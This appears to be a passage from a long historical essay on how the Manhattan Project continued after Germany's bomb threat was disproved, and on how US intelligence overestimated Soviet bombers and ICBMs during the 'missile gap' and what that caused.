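According to *The Public Health Crisis Conceptual Model*, a study of the Trinity test as a public health crisis, the government's published history of the project shows that officials knew some of the dangers of radiation and expected larger amounts of radioactive material to have more serious effects. The study treats the secrecy as necessary to keep a military advantage in the war with Japan, but argues that officials should have informed the affected communities after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki became public. Fear of Germany cannot explain the silence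 before the test, nor can the need to surprise Japan explain why it continued after August.

### What the Alsos mission found

Groves had good evidence about Germany well before the test from the Alsos mission, which he controlled. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014), he was infuriated to learn that the mission's name is Greek for "groves".

Clues from Paris and the Philips factory in Eindhoven led the Alsos team to the University of Strasbourg, which, according to HistoryNet, it entered with General Patton's troops in November 1944. The German scientists it arrested would not talk. Weizsäcker, the main target, was away in Germany, but he had left his papers and letters behind. The Concord Review's *a german bomb* (2023) describes agents pulling unburned scraps of scientific papers from a stove chimney. Groves later told the Allied supreme command that the haul was exceptionally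 complete and dependable.

Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, concluded late that month that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Besides the documents, he had evidence from laboratory inspections, interviews with scientists and measurements of radioactivity in river water, but he was not sure until later finds confirmed his conclusion. Groves seems to have had some doubt until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had captured the German scientists and materials.

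The historian Alex Wellerstein argues on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the Allies grew confident about the state of the German bomb program gradually, with no single moment at which they learned the truth. Someone in Groves's position could find the remaining doubt convenient, because the possibility of even a late German bomb could justify almost anything.

### Rotblat's resignation

News of the Strasbourg papers reached at least one scientist at Los Alamos. The New York Review of Books suggests that Groves told James Chadwick, who led the British team there, and that Chadwick told Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working under him. Rotblat had joined only to make sure that Hitler could not use a bomb unopposed. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

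In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he said he had realized as soon as he arrived, early in 1944, that his fear of a German bomb was groundless. Even the Americans, with their resources almost untouched by the war, were a long way from a bomb, so Germany could hardly be about to finish one. This is a useful way to estimate a rival's progress, because people who have tried to do something know how hard it is. But he stayed for most of a year after that.

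*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay Rotblat published in 1985, says that before he left, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily disproved it because the agents had included dates, and the embarrassed chief admitted that the file was worthless. The chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving, so Rotblat said it was because he was worried about his wife in Poland. The New York Review says that officials threatened him with arrest, while Belfield's post says deportation. Because of the chief's order, the one person who acted on the correction could not discuss it with his colleagues.

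Rotblat drew on conversations from before he resigned and from much later to explain why other scientists had stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. Scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others were willing to wait longer because they thought a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany was no longer a factor, but they feared for their careers. He thought these scientists were a minority and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

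Rotblat had left the project and was writing forty years later, so he may have judged those who stayed too harshly. But other evidence supports his point that many had never been there mainly because of Germany. Robert Christy, who worked on the Chicago reactor and then at Los Alamos, had motives that news about Germany could not weaken. He told the Nuclear Museum that he had joined because the work was more interesting than teaching, and he went to Los Alamos out of loyalty to Oppenheimer, whom he would have followed "to the ends of the earth".

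### New reasons for the bomb

The project's leaders had other uses in mind for the bomb before the German threat disappeared. In June 1943, Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that the program's emphasis would shift if they were thinking of using the bomb against Japan instead of Germany. It was mainly a deterrent against Germany, which might have a bomb too, but it would be a means of attack against Japan, which had no bomb to deter.

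Rotblat also remembered a dinner at the Chadwicks' house in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat admitted he might not have the exact words but was sure of the meaning. Two months earlier, Groves had told Dill that he could not yet rule out a German bomb. He may have held both views sincerely, but if Rotblat's memory is right, Groves's commitment to the bomb no longer depended on the German threat.

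Niels Bohr told Rotblat that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West. He proposed making the Soviet Union a partner in the bomb. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill blocked the plan. Ord notes that the plan would have given away few secrets, since Soviet spies already had the most advanced American work.

Much later, Szilard tried to stop the bomb's use against Japan, although The Spectator (1956) reports that he had been ready to drop it on Germany as a lesser evil than a Nazi victory. In July 1945 he circulated a petition among the project's scientists, dated the day after the Trinity test. The signers wrote that they had once feared atomic attack, but that Germany's defeat had removed the danger. They wanted Japan to be told the surrender terms and given a chance to accept them, and they asked the President to consider his responsibility for what might follow if the United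 States used the bomb first. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. A panel of scientists had also tried and failed to think of a convincing way to demonstrate the bomb without killing people.

### A correction that came late

By the time Goudsmit reported from Strasbourg, the government had already spent most of what the bomb would cost. Ord gives the example of gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium-235, which took 27 per cent of the project's budget. Building the plant accounted for 89 per cent of that, and running it was comparatively cheap. Starting a bomb project in late 1944 for use against Japan would have cost nearly two billion dollars and taken years. Finishing the existing one cost far less, so an official could reasonably regret starting it and still want to continue.

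The work on radioactive poisons also began with an overestimate of Germany, but unlike the bomb project, it stopped after the estimate was corrected. The work was still theoretical then, and nobody had built factories for it or found another enemy to use it on. Two cases cannot show that the timing of the correction made the difference, and an earlier correction might not have stopped the bomb, which the MAUD committee had wanted for reasons beyond Germany. The British conclusion at the end of 1943 changed little, although the expensive plants were already under construction by then. Ord thinks some scientists might have left if they had learned in 1942 that Germany had given up. He adds that accurate news before then would probably have sped up the American effort, because the German program was still a serious competitor.

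In 1961 American leaders again learned that a feared rival was behind them, this time in missiles, and they too kept building.

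## How the bomber and missile gaps were estimated

American analysts overestimated Soviet bombers before they overestimated Soviet missiles. In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new heavy jet bomber, which NATO called the Bison, over a Moscow airfield for the annual Aviation Day. By the usual account, ten aircraft passed the reviewing stand, turned around out of sight, picked up eight more and flew past again, so Western observers counted 28. Analysts treated these aircraft as the early output of a production line. They estimated how many bombers such a factory could build, assuming that output would rise as workers gained experience, as it did in American plants. They also assumed Soviet leaders wanted a fleet to match the American one. Within about a year, some forecasts put the Soviet fleet at 800 heavy bombers by 1960.

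In July 1956 the CIA began flying the U-2 over the Soviet Union, a spy plane that cruised too high for Soviet fighters to reach. Its photographs of long-range bomber bases showed far fewer Bisons than the Air Force had expected, and the forecasts came down. By June 1961 most of the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 150 heavy bombers and tankers, while the Air Force estimated 175. Analysts at the CIA (1961) considered these estimates fairly secure because they had good information on how many aircraft the factories made and which units flew them.

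Analysts did not become more sceptical about Soviet missiles after the bomber estimates were corrected. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA historical study by Bird and Bird, says the feared bomber force was disproved just as the Soviet missile effort became evident. The small bomber force even became a reason to expect a large missile force. In a 1968 review of the missile estimates, included in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), CIA official Howard Stoertz listed among the influences on the estimators the belief that Soviet leaders had cut back their bombers in favour of missiles.

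### From four launches to 500 missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test, and that autumn the Soviet Union launched the first two artificial satellites, the Sputniks. In December the American agencies agreed on a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), which forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready to fire two or three years after its first ten. The estimate sets out the analysts' reasoning in detail.

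The estimators began with the flight tests. American intelligence had detected four launches from the new Soviet range at Tyuratam, in Central Asia. Two had carried the Sputniks, and the others might also have been satellite tests. An intelligence officer on the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the armed forces, thought they were, and recorded his view that the ICBM flight-test program had not yet begun. The majority answered that the rockets' purpose mattered little, because the first few firings would mainly test the engines and stage separation.

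The analysts then estimated when the first Soviet ICBMs would be ready. Soviet crews had fired more than 300 shorter-range missiles from an older test range since 1953, including 22 in a single month. From this record, the analysts expected ICBM tests to reach three or four a month, and they thought the missile would need 20 to 50 tests. They concluded that the Soviet Union would probably have its first ten prototypes, with trained crews and finished launch sites, between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

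The analysts did not know which factories were working on the missile and had no direct evidence of preparations to mass-produce it. They therefore worked from a hypothetical program of 500 missiles at 50 sites, figures they said they had "selected arbitrarily". They estimated that factories making six or seven test missiles a month would take 10 to 14 months to reach a peak of 40 a month. The factories might have to make more than 700 missiles to supply 500 to the sites, since crews would need others for training and testing. The analysts also estimated the cost of four ways of basing the force, including one with 50 trains that would each carry ten missiles. Their estimates ranged from $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion, which they thought the Soviet economy could easily bear.

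This arithmetic shows only what the Soviet Union could have done, and the analysts wrote that they had no evidence of an actual plan to carry out this program. The exercise became a warning because they assumed that the Soviet Union would seek a substantial force "as rapidly as possible". They based this urgency on how valuable they thought ICBMs were to Soviet leaders. They took the size of the program from a round number, and a different one would have produced a different forecast from the same four launches.

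### Why the forecasts came down so slowly

Analysts could check the assumption of urgency against the number of Soviet missile tests. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, regularly consulted a panel of American missile experts chaired by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, reports that in November 1958, after ten tests, the panel expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet program was moving at a deliberate pace, and the agencies stopped thinking of it as a crash program.

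This was a sound use of evidence, but it changed the expected schedule much more than the expected final force. Since the tests continued, the panel did not doubt that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile it was testing, which American intelligence called the SS-6. It now thought there might be up to 400 or 500 missiles by late 1962. Parkinson and Potter say the main flaw of the next major estimate was the failure to see that Soviet leaders had decided to limit the SS-6. They add that the continued testing was the strongest evidence available at the time. But the Soviet Union also used the SS-6 as its space rocket, so it had a reason to keep launching it whether or not it wanted an arsenal.

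That next estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, appeared in February 1960. This time the analysts tried to estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union wanted. They calculated that 400 to 500 on launchers in mid-1961 would give it a very good chance of severely damaging the bases of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force, and missile sites not protected against blast. Only a crash program could produce that many by then, and they saw no sign of one. They also thought enough American bombers, submarines and protected missiles would survive to retaliate, so Soviet leaders would not consider such a force worth the cost. They expected a smaller force instead, one that could deter an American attack or strike first in an emergency, and forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. Parkinson and Potter explain that the low figure corresponded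 to the output of one factory and the high figure to that of two.

Dulles had to defend the new forecasts at a hostile Senate hearing in January 1960. A week earlier Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, had told Congress that the agencies were now estimating what the Soviet Union would probably do instead of what it could do. Dulles insisted that this change of method was only part of the reason the forecasts had changed, and that the agencies also had more evidence. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* argues that much of the public alarm came from comparing possible Soviet forces with American forces that were actually planned. Estimating probable forces removed that mistake, but it also made the forecast depend more on Soviet intentions, the part of the problem analysts knew least about.

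By August 1960 the analysts no longer trusted their calculation of Soviet needs. They wrote in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that small changes in the assumptions altered the results too much for the calculation to be a reliable guide. They sketched three illustrative Soviet programs, with 200, 400 and 700 launchers by mid-1963, and the head of each agency chose the one he thought closest to the truth. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the CIA's choice implied 150 Soviet launchers in mid-1961, the Army and Navy's choice implied 50, and the Air Force's implied 200.

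The table compares the estimates with the number of launchers the Soviet Union had. The actual numbers come from Parkinson and Potter's later analysis of the whole Soviet program. All the estimates counted launchers except the 1957 one, which counted missiles at launch sites.

| Estimate | Forecast for | Main forecast | Dissents | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 at the earliest | 500 | None on the number | 4 |
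| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | Air Force 185; Army and Navy about 140 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | Air Force 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | Air Force 200; Army and Navy 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | Air Force 700; Army and Navy 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | Air Force at least 120; State Department 75–125; Army and Navy "a few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | Air Force 550; State Department 200–450; Army and Navy 100–200 | 91 |
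| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | Air Force about 50 in mid-1961 | 4 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | Air Force 250 | 91 |

The Arms Control Association counts two deployed Soviet ICBMs at the end of 1960, so the total for that period is uncertain by a missile or two, but this hardly affects the size of the error. In February 1960 the agencies' estimate for mid-1961, less than a year and a half away, was at least 35 times too high. In June 1961 their main estimate of the force that existed that month was still at least 12 times too high.

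### Why the agencies read the same evidence differently

Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the national estimates, dictated a briefing note in February 1961 that is preserved in Stoertz's CIA review. Kent was confident about the tests, because American intelligence detected nearly all successful Soviet launches and could work out the missile's range, engines and likely accuracy. But he had only fragments of evidence on production and deployment. He would have preferred to give no numbers, but he felt the agencies had to, because military planners needed a figure and the ICBM was the one threat for which the United States had no answer.

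Much of the disagreement was about why nobody had found a launch site outside the test range. The Air Force thought this showed only that American coverage was poor. Soviet security was strict, the U-2 had photographed only part of the country, and analysts could not expect to find more than a small portion of the program. Stoertz writes that the estimators in general similarly concluded that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment.

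The Army objected that the agencies were throwing away useful evidence. In a dissent of August 1960, its intelligence chief wrote that much of what the agencies knew consisted of negative indications, and that calling this evidence insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". By June 1961 he and his Navy counterpart had set out a detailed case in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The SS-6 ICBM weighed about twice as much as the American Atlas missile, used fuel that crews could not store in it for long, and depended on railways. They argued that building launchers for it would be a large undertaking that American intelligence should have noticed. In other missile programs, the Soviet Union had built a trial launcher at the test range before or during construction in the field. No such launcher for the SS-6 appeared at the Tyuratam test range until 1960. They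 therefore estimated that there were only "a few" operational launchers.

The CIA's specialists had begun to worry about the same thing. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led its work on Soviet missiles, asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles in the United States. Inlow estimated that deploying 500 missiles on the forecast schedule might need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Gaps in the U-2's coverage could explain why nobody had seen a particular launch site, but not why there was no trace of work on that scale. The contradiction baffled Proctor and Inlow, and the CIA kept its forecast high for the time being.

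The Air Force kept its own long list of suspected launch sites and was slow to share its evidence. Colonel Earl McFarland, an Air Force officer who chaired the interagency committee on missiles, had to formally ask his own service for the material behind its briefing. In the spring of 1960, a working group examined about 95 possible locations. It confirmed only the test range, rated four other sites as possible, and rated none as probable. In June 1961 the Air Force still claimed to have reasonably good evidence of 10 to 15 operational complexes, each with several launchers.

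The agencies also disagreed about Soviet aims. The Air Force intelligence chief believed that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would build whatever force that required, so his forecasts kept rising, to 1,450 launchers by mid-1966. Most of his colleagues thought that Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles to deter and intimidate the United States, and that cost and uncertainty would restrain them. They based this view on Soviet doctrine and past behaviour, but had no evidence about what the leaders had decided to build. Both views were guesses about Soviet decisions, and both produced figures that were far too high.

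The State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, objected that the June 1961 estimate should include the largest force the Soviet Union could have, which he put at 200 launchers, as well as the probable one. He thought a force of 200 was definitely less likely than one half that size, but believed officials needed to know they could not rule it out. This is a reasonable request when the evidence is thin, but readers may remember the largest number and forget how unlikely its author thought it was.

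Self-interest seems to explain only part of the overestimates. It probably explains why the Air Force's numbers were always the highest, since the Air Force ran the American bombers and ICBMs and a large Soviet threat helped its case for more of them. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Arms Control Association agrees that the Air Force benefited from high numbers but finds it difficult to reach firm conclusions about its motives. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had an interest in low numbers, and their estimates were the most accurate. But the CIA had no missiles of its own and still overestimated badly. The shared habit of hedging towards the worst case, which Garthoff described in the estimates of the early 1950s, seems to have mattered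 as much as any service's interest in its budget.

### What Khrushchev's boasts added

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, deliberately encouraged the mistake. On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". At other times he claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When his son Sergei asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered, according to the Arms Control Association, that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power.

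Analysts did not accept every Soviet boast. Inlow asked specialists in Soviet propaganda to study Moscow's statements about its rockets, and in June 1959 he and Proctor wrote a paper on the specialists' findings. In it they still accepted as fact that mass production had begun, as Inlow had already done in a memorandum for the White House that January. In August 1960 the agencies still thought mass production had probably started in early 1959, although they had no direct evidence of how many missiles the factories were making.

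American analysts trusted Soviet missile claims partly because similar claims had been true. When TASS announced the first ICBM test in 1957, fragmentary American evidence of the flight supported the announcement. The CIA noted in its 1957 estimate that earlier Soviet statements of this kind had generally reflected real achievements. Khrushchev could exaggerate the number of missiles convincingly because the missile existed and the world had seen the satellites it launched.

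The bluff also affected how analysts read Soviet behaviour. In September 1961 the Air Force gave the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" as one of its four main reasons for believing in a larger Soviet missile force. This assumed that Khrushchev would act aggressively only if he had the missiles to support it. But if he was trying to make the Americans overestimate his strength, they should have expected him to act aggressively even with very few missiles.

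### Shorter-range missiles and the British estimates

American analysts estimated the Soviet missiles that could reach Europe much more accurately. In February 1960 they forecast 250 launchers in mid-1961 for the two main types, which had ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles. The following year CIA analysts used new evidence to confirm a force of about 250 to 300. They had wrongly expected mobile units to carry the missiles to scattered launch points, but most or all of the units used fixed sites. Soviet planners also seemed to want more of these missiles than the analysts had supposed.

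The same agencies, using similar methods, were roughly right about the Soviet Union's shorter-range missiles and wildly wrong about its ICBMs. Soviet crews had been firing the shorter-range missiles since the early 1950s, and American intelligence had collected a good deal on their production, training and deployment. It had little evidence on ICBMs beyond the tests, so its ICBM estimates depended much more on assumptions about Soviet aims.

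British analysts came closer than the Americans on ICBMs but did poorly on the shorter-range missiles, which threatened Britain directly. Better sources can hardly explain this, since the two countries shared most of their intelligence. More likely, the British expected Soviet leaders to be more cautious about spending on a first generation of expensive weapons. That expectation would have suited the SS-6, which Soviet leaders chose not to build in quantity, but misled the British about the missiles facing Europe, which the Soviet Union was deploying by the hundred. Also, no British service was asking for an ICBM force, so a low forecast did not conflict with any service's plans. If this is right, the British success on ICBMs owed something to luck and does not show that they had a better method.

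### Satellites, an explosion and a spy

The U-2 might have settled the question a year earlier. On 1 May 1960 the pilot Francis Gary Powers set out to photograph several places, including Plesetsk and Yur'ya, two suspected ICBM sites in northern Russia. A Soviet missile shot down his plane, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. Parkinson and Potter think his photographs would have identified launch facilities at both places and shown that the Soviet Union was preparing for a second type of ICBM, which would have cast doubt on the forecasts.

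Satellites soon replaced the aircraft. Corona, a secret American program, put cameras into orbit and returned the film to Earth in capsules. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, brought back 20 pounds of film, and a mission that December photographed an ICBM site for the first time. The pictures showed less detail than those from the U-2 but covered far more ground, and they improved over the following months.

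Another clue came from an accident. On 25 October 1960 Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into Tyuratam that day, followed by three months without a launch. They gradually worked out that a new type of ICBM had exploded during its first test, killing or injuring many officials and technicians. Launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that the new missile existed, and a third type appeared in April. Both new types were successors to the SS-6. The forecasts had assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 widely, but analysts now had reason to suspect that it was waiting for a better missile.

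Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who had volunteered to spy for the CIA and the British, gave the same answer in April 1961. In a report dated 16 May, the CIA recorded his view that the missile gap was a hoax. Penkovsky said Khrushchev wanted people to believe in a tremendous ICBM program when it was practically nonexistent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because the government could direct the whole economy towards building them. He supplied thousands of pages of documents. In response, Inlow recognized that, after three years of urgent collection, the evidence for Soviet production, deployment and training "really hadn't been much".

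### The June and September 1961 estimates

Penkovsky's report did not convince the agencies by itself. Three weeks later, in the CIA's June 1961 estimate, the majority put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 operational launchers. This was lower than the previous year's figure, but they reached it in a similar way. They believed they had reasonably good evidence for two to four launch complexes, mainly at Plesetsk and Polyarnyy Ural, and raised the total to between 10 and 15 complexes to allow for those they had probably missed. To forecast later years, they added 50 to 100 launchers a year, based on their sense of the program's pace. Soviet builders had in fact abandoned Polyarnyy Ural in 1959.

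Using satellite photographs taken that summer, the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which appeared on 21 September, positively identified three ICBM complexes under construction. Their launch pads resembled a new pair at the test range, where trucks brought the missiles to the pad, whereas the SS-6 needed massive launchers with their own railway track. The analysts concluded that the new sites were for a newer missile, which would not be ready until the second half of 1962. The only launchers that could already be working were those for the SS-6, at the test range and perhaps at Plesetsk. The analysts estimated that there were 10 to 25 of these, with the high figure allowing for a few sites that the satellites had missed.

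They could also forecast launcher numbers for the next two years from sites they could see. A typical complex had eight launchers and took 18 months to two years to build, so anything ready by mid-1963 would have to be under construction by the end of 1961. For the high forecast, they assumed that 25 launchers already existed, eight complexes were under way and four more would soon begin. Those 12 complexes would add 96 launchers, making 121, which they rounded to 125. For the low forecast, they assumed 10 existing launchers and eight new complexes, which would add 64 launchers, making 74, which they rounded to 75. The actual number in mid-1963 was 91.

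The photographs also supported part of the Air Force's argument. Analysts had never suspected two of the five confirmed or possible sites, Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, so the failure to find a site had not proved that there was none. But construction at Yoshkar-Ola was many months behind that at Yur'ya, and Kostroma also seemed to be at an early stage. The Air Force still dissented, estimating about 50 launchers in mid-1961. It argued that the Soviet Union could have adapted the new type of pad for the SS-6 and would have deployed a reliable missile that had been ready for more than 18 months. The majority had thought the adaptation technically possible, but it would have required redesigning much of the equipment for handling and fuelling the missile.

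The June estimate gives the Soviet Union 50 to 100 ICBM launchers, although accounts that follow Daniel Ellsberg credit it with revealing that there were only four ICBMs. Its "two to four" refers to complexes, each of which would have had several launchers. It also says that the Soviet Union might already be able to attack every operational SAC air base with missiles alone. Even the September estimate gives 10 to 25 launchers. It says that one site, Plesetsk, might have as few as two launchers and that "four or more is also possible". The figure of four for the whole force comes from later analysis, which Parkinson and Potter used for their comparison. The popular accounts are therefore right about how few missiles there were but wrong about when the government knew.

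## What the missile gap caused

Estimates of Soviet missiles were secret, but within a few months of Sputnik Americans were arguing about them in public. The first alarm came from a study that had begun as an inquiry into civil defence.

### The Gaither Report

In April 1957, six months before Sputnik, the US National Security Council ordered several studies of shelters and other civil defence measures. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, one of these studies became known as the Gaither Report, after the panel's chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. More than ninety people took part, and they presented their findings on 7 November, four days after the second Sputnik launch. The full text is in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976).

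The council had asked how best to protect the population. The panel recommended fallout shelters but gave the bombers of Strategic Air Command higher priority, because it thought their threat of retaliation prevented war. It expected the Soviet Union to have a significant number of ICBMs by 1959. The United States would probably have no comparable force by then, and no reliable radar warning of a missile attack until 1961 or 1962. Between those dates, Soviet missiles might destroy the American bombers on the ground, and Soviet bombers could then attack a country that had lost most of its ability to retaliate.

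The panel admitted that the government had too few solid facts about Soviet capabilities and said it should collect more, even at some risk. It was less careful about Soviet aims. It wrote that it had found no evidence "to refute the conclusion" that they were expansionist, which put the burden of proof on anyone who doubted this.

The panel wanted the government to raise the planned force of ICBMs from 80 to 600, and the force of intermediate-range missiles, which needed bases overseas, from 60 to 240. The Navy was developing Polaris, a missile for submarines, and planned to have the first missiles ready in 1963 and six submarines by 1965. The panel wanted the first missiles at least a year sooner and about three times as many submarines. These steps and protecting the bombers would cost $19 billion over five years, and shelters and other defences would cost another $25 billion. The whole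 defence budget was then $38 billion a year.

Eisenhower adopted little of this. The congressional committee that printed the report in 1976 found a slight increase in defence spending and no immediate effect on strategic programs. A popular account, *This Day In History*, says he put more money into ICBMs but ignored most of the other recommendations.

### Leaks, the Senate and the 1960 campaign

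Many of the panel's conclusions soon reached the press. In the JFK Library discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali said that the Air Force also leaked its own estimates, which rested on the wildest assumptions about Soviet missiles. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop used these figures to lead the public debate.

According to John Prados, another historian on the panel, Allen Dulles declined to tell senators what was in the estimate of early 1960, so Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, asked him to divide 36 by 12. Dulles did, and the next day's New York Times reported that he had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead. The United States had 12 Atlas missiles, its first ICBMs, at the time. But according to the Arms Control Association, 36 was the CIA's forecast for the end of 1960, so if Prados remembered the numbers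 correctly, Symington was comparing future Soviet missiles with existing American ones.

Eisenhower had better evidence than his critics but could not use it, because a convincing reply would have revealed the secret U-2 flights over Soviet bases. When he denied that there was a gap, people who had read the leaked figures thought he was either lying or a fool, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan. The Soviet Union exposed the flights by shooting down a U-2 in May 1960, but publishing the photographs would not have settled the argument. The Air Force could still have said that the missiles were in places the U-2 had not photographed, and Eisenhower would have had to contradict his own intelligence agencies, whose estimate still forecast a Soviet lead.

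John F. Kennedy had used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and made it a theme of his run for president. In October 1960, according to the Arms Control Association, he predicted on television that the Soviet Union would soon lead in missiles, which he called "very decisive weapons of war". Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that he had already been briefed on Soviet missiles and bombers, contrary to the common claim that he did not know better because he had no access to the intelligence. Dulles briefed him at home for over two hours on 23 July 1960, and briefed his running mate, Lyndon Johnson, five days later.

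Dulles could not have told Kennedy in the briefing that the gap was false, because he did not know that himself. At the end of June 1961 the United States had 42 ICBMs, so if the official forecast of at least 140 Soviet launchers had been right, the Soviet Union would have had more than three times as many. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles, the official who knew most about Soviet missiles, replied that this was a question for the Defense Department. Kennedy went on campaigning. He exaggerated, and he preferred the Air Force's numbers to what Eisenhower's officials told him, but the official estimate supported his main claim.

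In February 1961, after Kennedy won, his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, gave Pentagon reporters a background briefing, and the government began to back away from the claim of a missile gap. TIME's *The Missile Gap Flap* quotes a Republican newspaper that called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign", and adds that the number of missiles mattered less than whether American forces could survive a surprise attack. The Gaither panel had also been concerned about survival, although the public debate had mostly been about numbers.

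### Ellsberg at RAND

People who had seen the secret estimates believed in the missile gap as firmly as those who had not. Daniel Ellsberg first worked at RAND in the summer of 1958, when the secret predictions of Soviet superiority were at their height. *Are you really in a race?* recounts that he spent seventy hours a week reading classified studies and later told his former Harvard adviser that he would gladly work without pay. Nearly every department at RAND was working on how to keep a Soviet missile attack from disarming the United States.

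RAND's analysts were known for arguing bluntly, and at Ellsberg's first meeting a senior colleague told him he was absolutely wrong. But they were arguing about what to do if the estimates of Soviet missiles were right. When Ellsberg learned in 1961 how few missiles the Soviets had, he concluded that this alone invalidated almost every classified study he had worked on.

He also no longer believed that the Soviet Union was pursuing world conquest as Hitler had, because it could have built many more missiles in the years since its first test and had not. A small first generation of missiles is weak evidence for this, since a government that wanted conquest might also wait for a better missile. But Soviet records opened since then partly support him. Naftali says they make clear that Soviet leaders were not seeking the ability to strike first and were afraid that the United States would attack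 them.

Kaplan thinks CIA analysts were slow to accept their own findings because a low missile count meant giving up their explanation of what the Soviet Union was trying to do. Almost everyone in the intelligence agencies assumed the Soviet Union wanted to be able to disarm the United States, which it could not do with 40 or 50 missiles.

### American missiles before and after Sputnik

Belfield estimates that the missile gap brought forward both the development and the stockpiling of ICBMs by about five years. The estimate is much more convincing for stockpiling.

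Eisenhower had made the ICBM a top national priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The United States tried and failed to fly an Atlas in June 1957, before the first successful Soviet ICBM test. The Gaither panel expected the first American ICBMs during 1959 and thought that launch sites and trained crews, rather than the missile itself, would then limit the pace of deployment. The first Atlas became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet ICBM went on duty. The fear of a gap may have brought the American ICBM forward by some months, but hardly by five years.

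The number of missiles changed far more. When the Gaither panel reported, the government planned to have 80 ICBMs. In September 1961 it planned to have 363 by mid-1963. Submarines carried 80 Polaris missiles by mid-1961, at least a year and a half ahead of schedule. The panel had wanted to shorten that schedule by a year. This suggests that the 1976 committee understated how much changed under Eisenhower.

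Even so, it is hard to say how much of this the estimates caused. Whatever the intelligence agencies thought, Sputnik had frightened Americans and Polaris would have appealed to the Navy. Belfield chose five years because the Soviet Union began its own large build-up about that much later. This assumes that the United States would otherwise have kept to the Soviet timetable. But the Soviet Union was waiting for better missiles, and it may later have built more of them because the United States had built so many.

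### A thousand Minutemen

The best evidence of what the belief in a missile gap caused comes from 1961, when officials learned that the belief was false but still had to decide how many missiles to buy. Most would be Minutemen, solid-fuel ICBMs that could be kept ready to fire in scattered underground silos.

On 26 January 1961, the team behind a Pentagon study told McNamara that the United States could keep a strong ability to retaliate even against threats far larger than any in the intelligence estimates, according to an Office of the Historian *Editorial Note*. Shapley's *Promise and Power* (2013) reports that the team thought 200 Polaris missiles would be enough to deter a Soviet attack. McNamara also heard from RAND analysts, who persuaded him that the country needed more than this minimum. Kennedy sped up the Polaris program on 30 January and again on 28 March.

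By September, McNamara no longer believed the Soviets were rushing their build-up. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* described it as appearing to be "deliberately paced, not a crash program". He still recommended expanding the force to 900 Minuteman missiles in silos by mid-1967 and 1,000 a year later, with another 100 on trains.

The fear of Soviet missiles still affected McNamara's calculations. He put the existing Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers, although the agencies' new estimate that month was 10 to 25. His list of targets for 1967 included 400 to 1,100 protected Soviet ICBM silos, though he wrote that there was no evidence the Soviet Union was building any. These hypothetical silos were the largest item on the list. His own tables show that, on middling assumptions, the force he recommended would destroy only 7 per cent of them after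 a Soviet attack, and the larger force that the Air Force and Navy wanted would destroy 25 per cent. Either force would destroy 79 per cent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities, so the extra missiles added nothing to the threat against cities.

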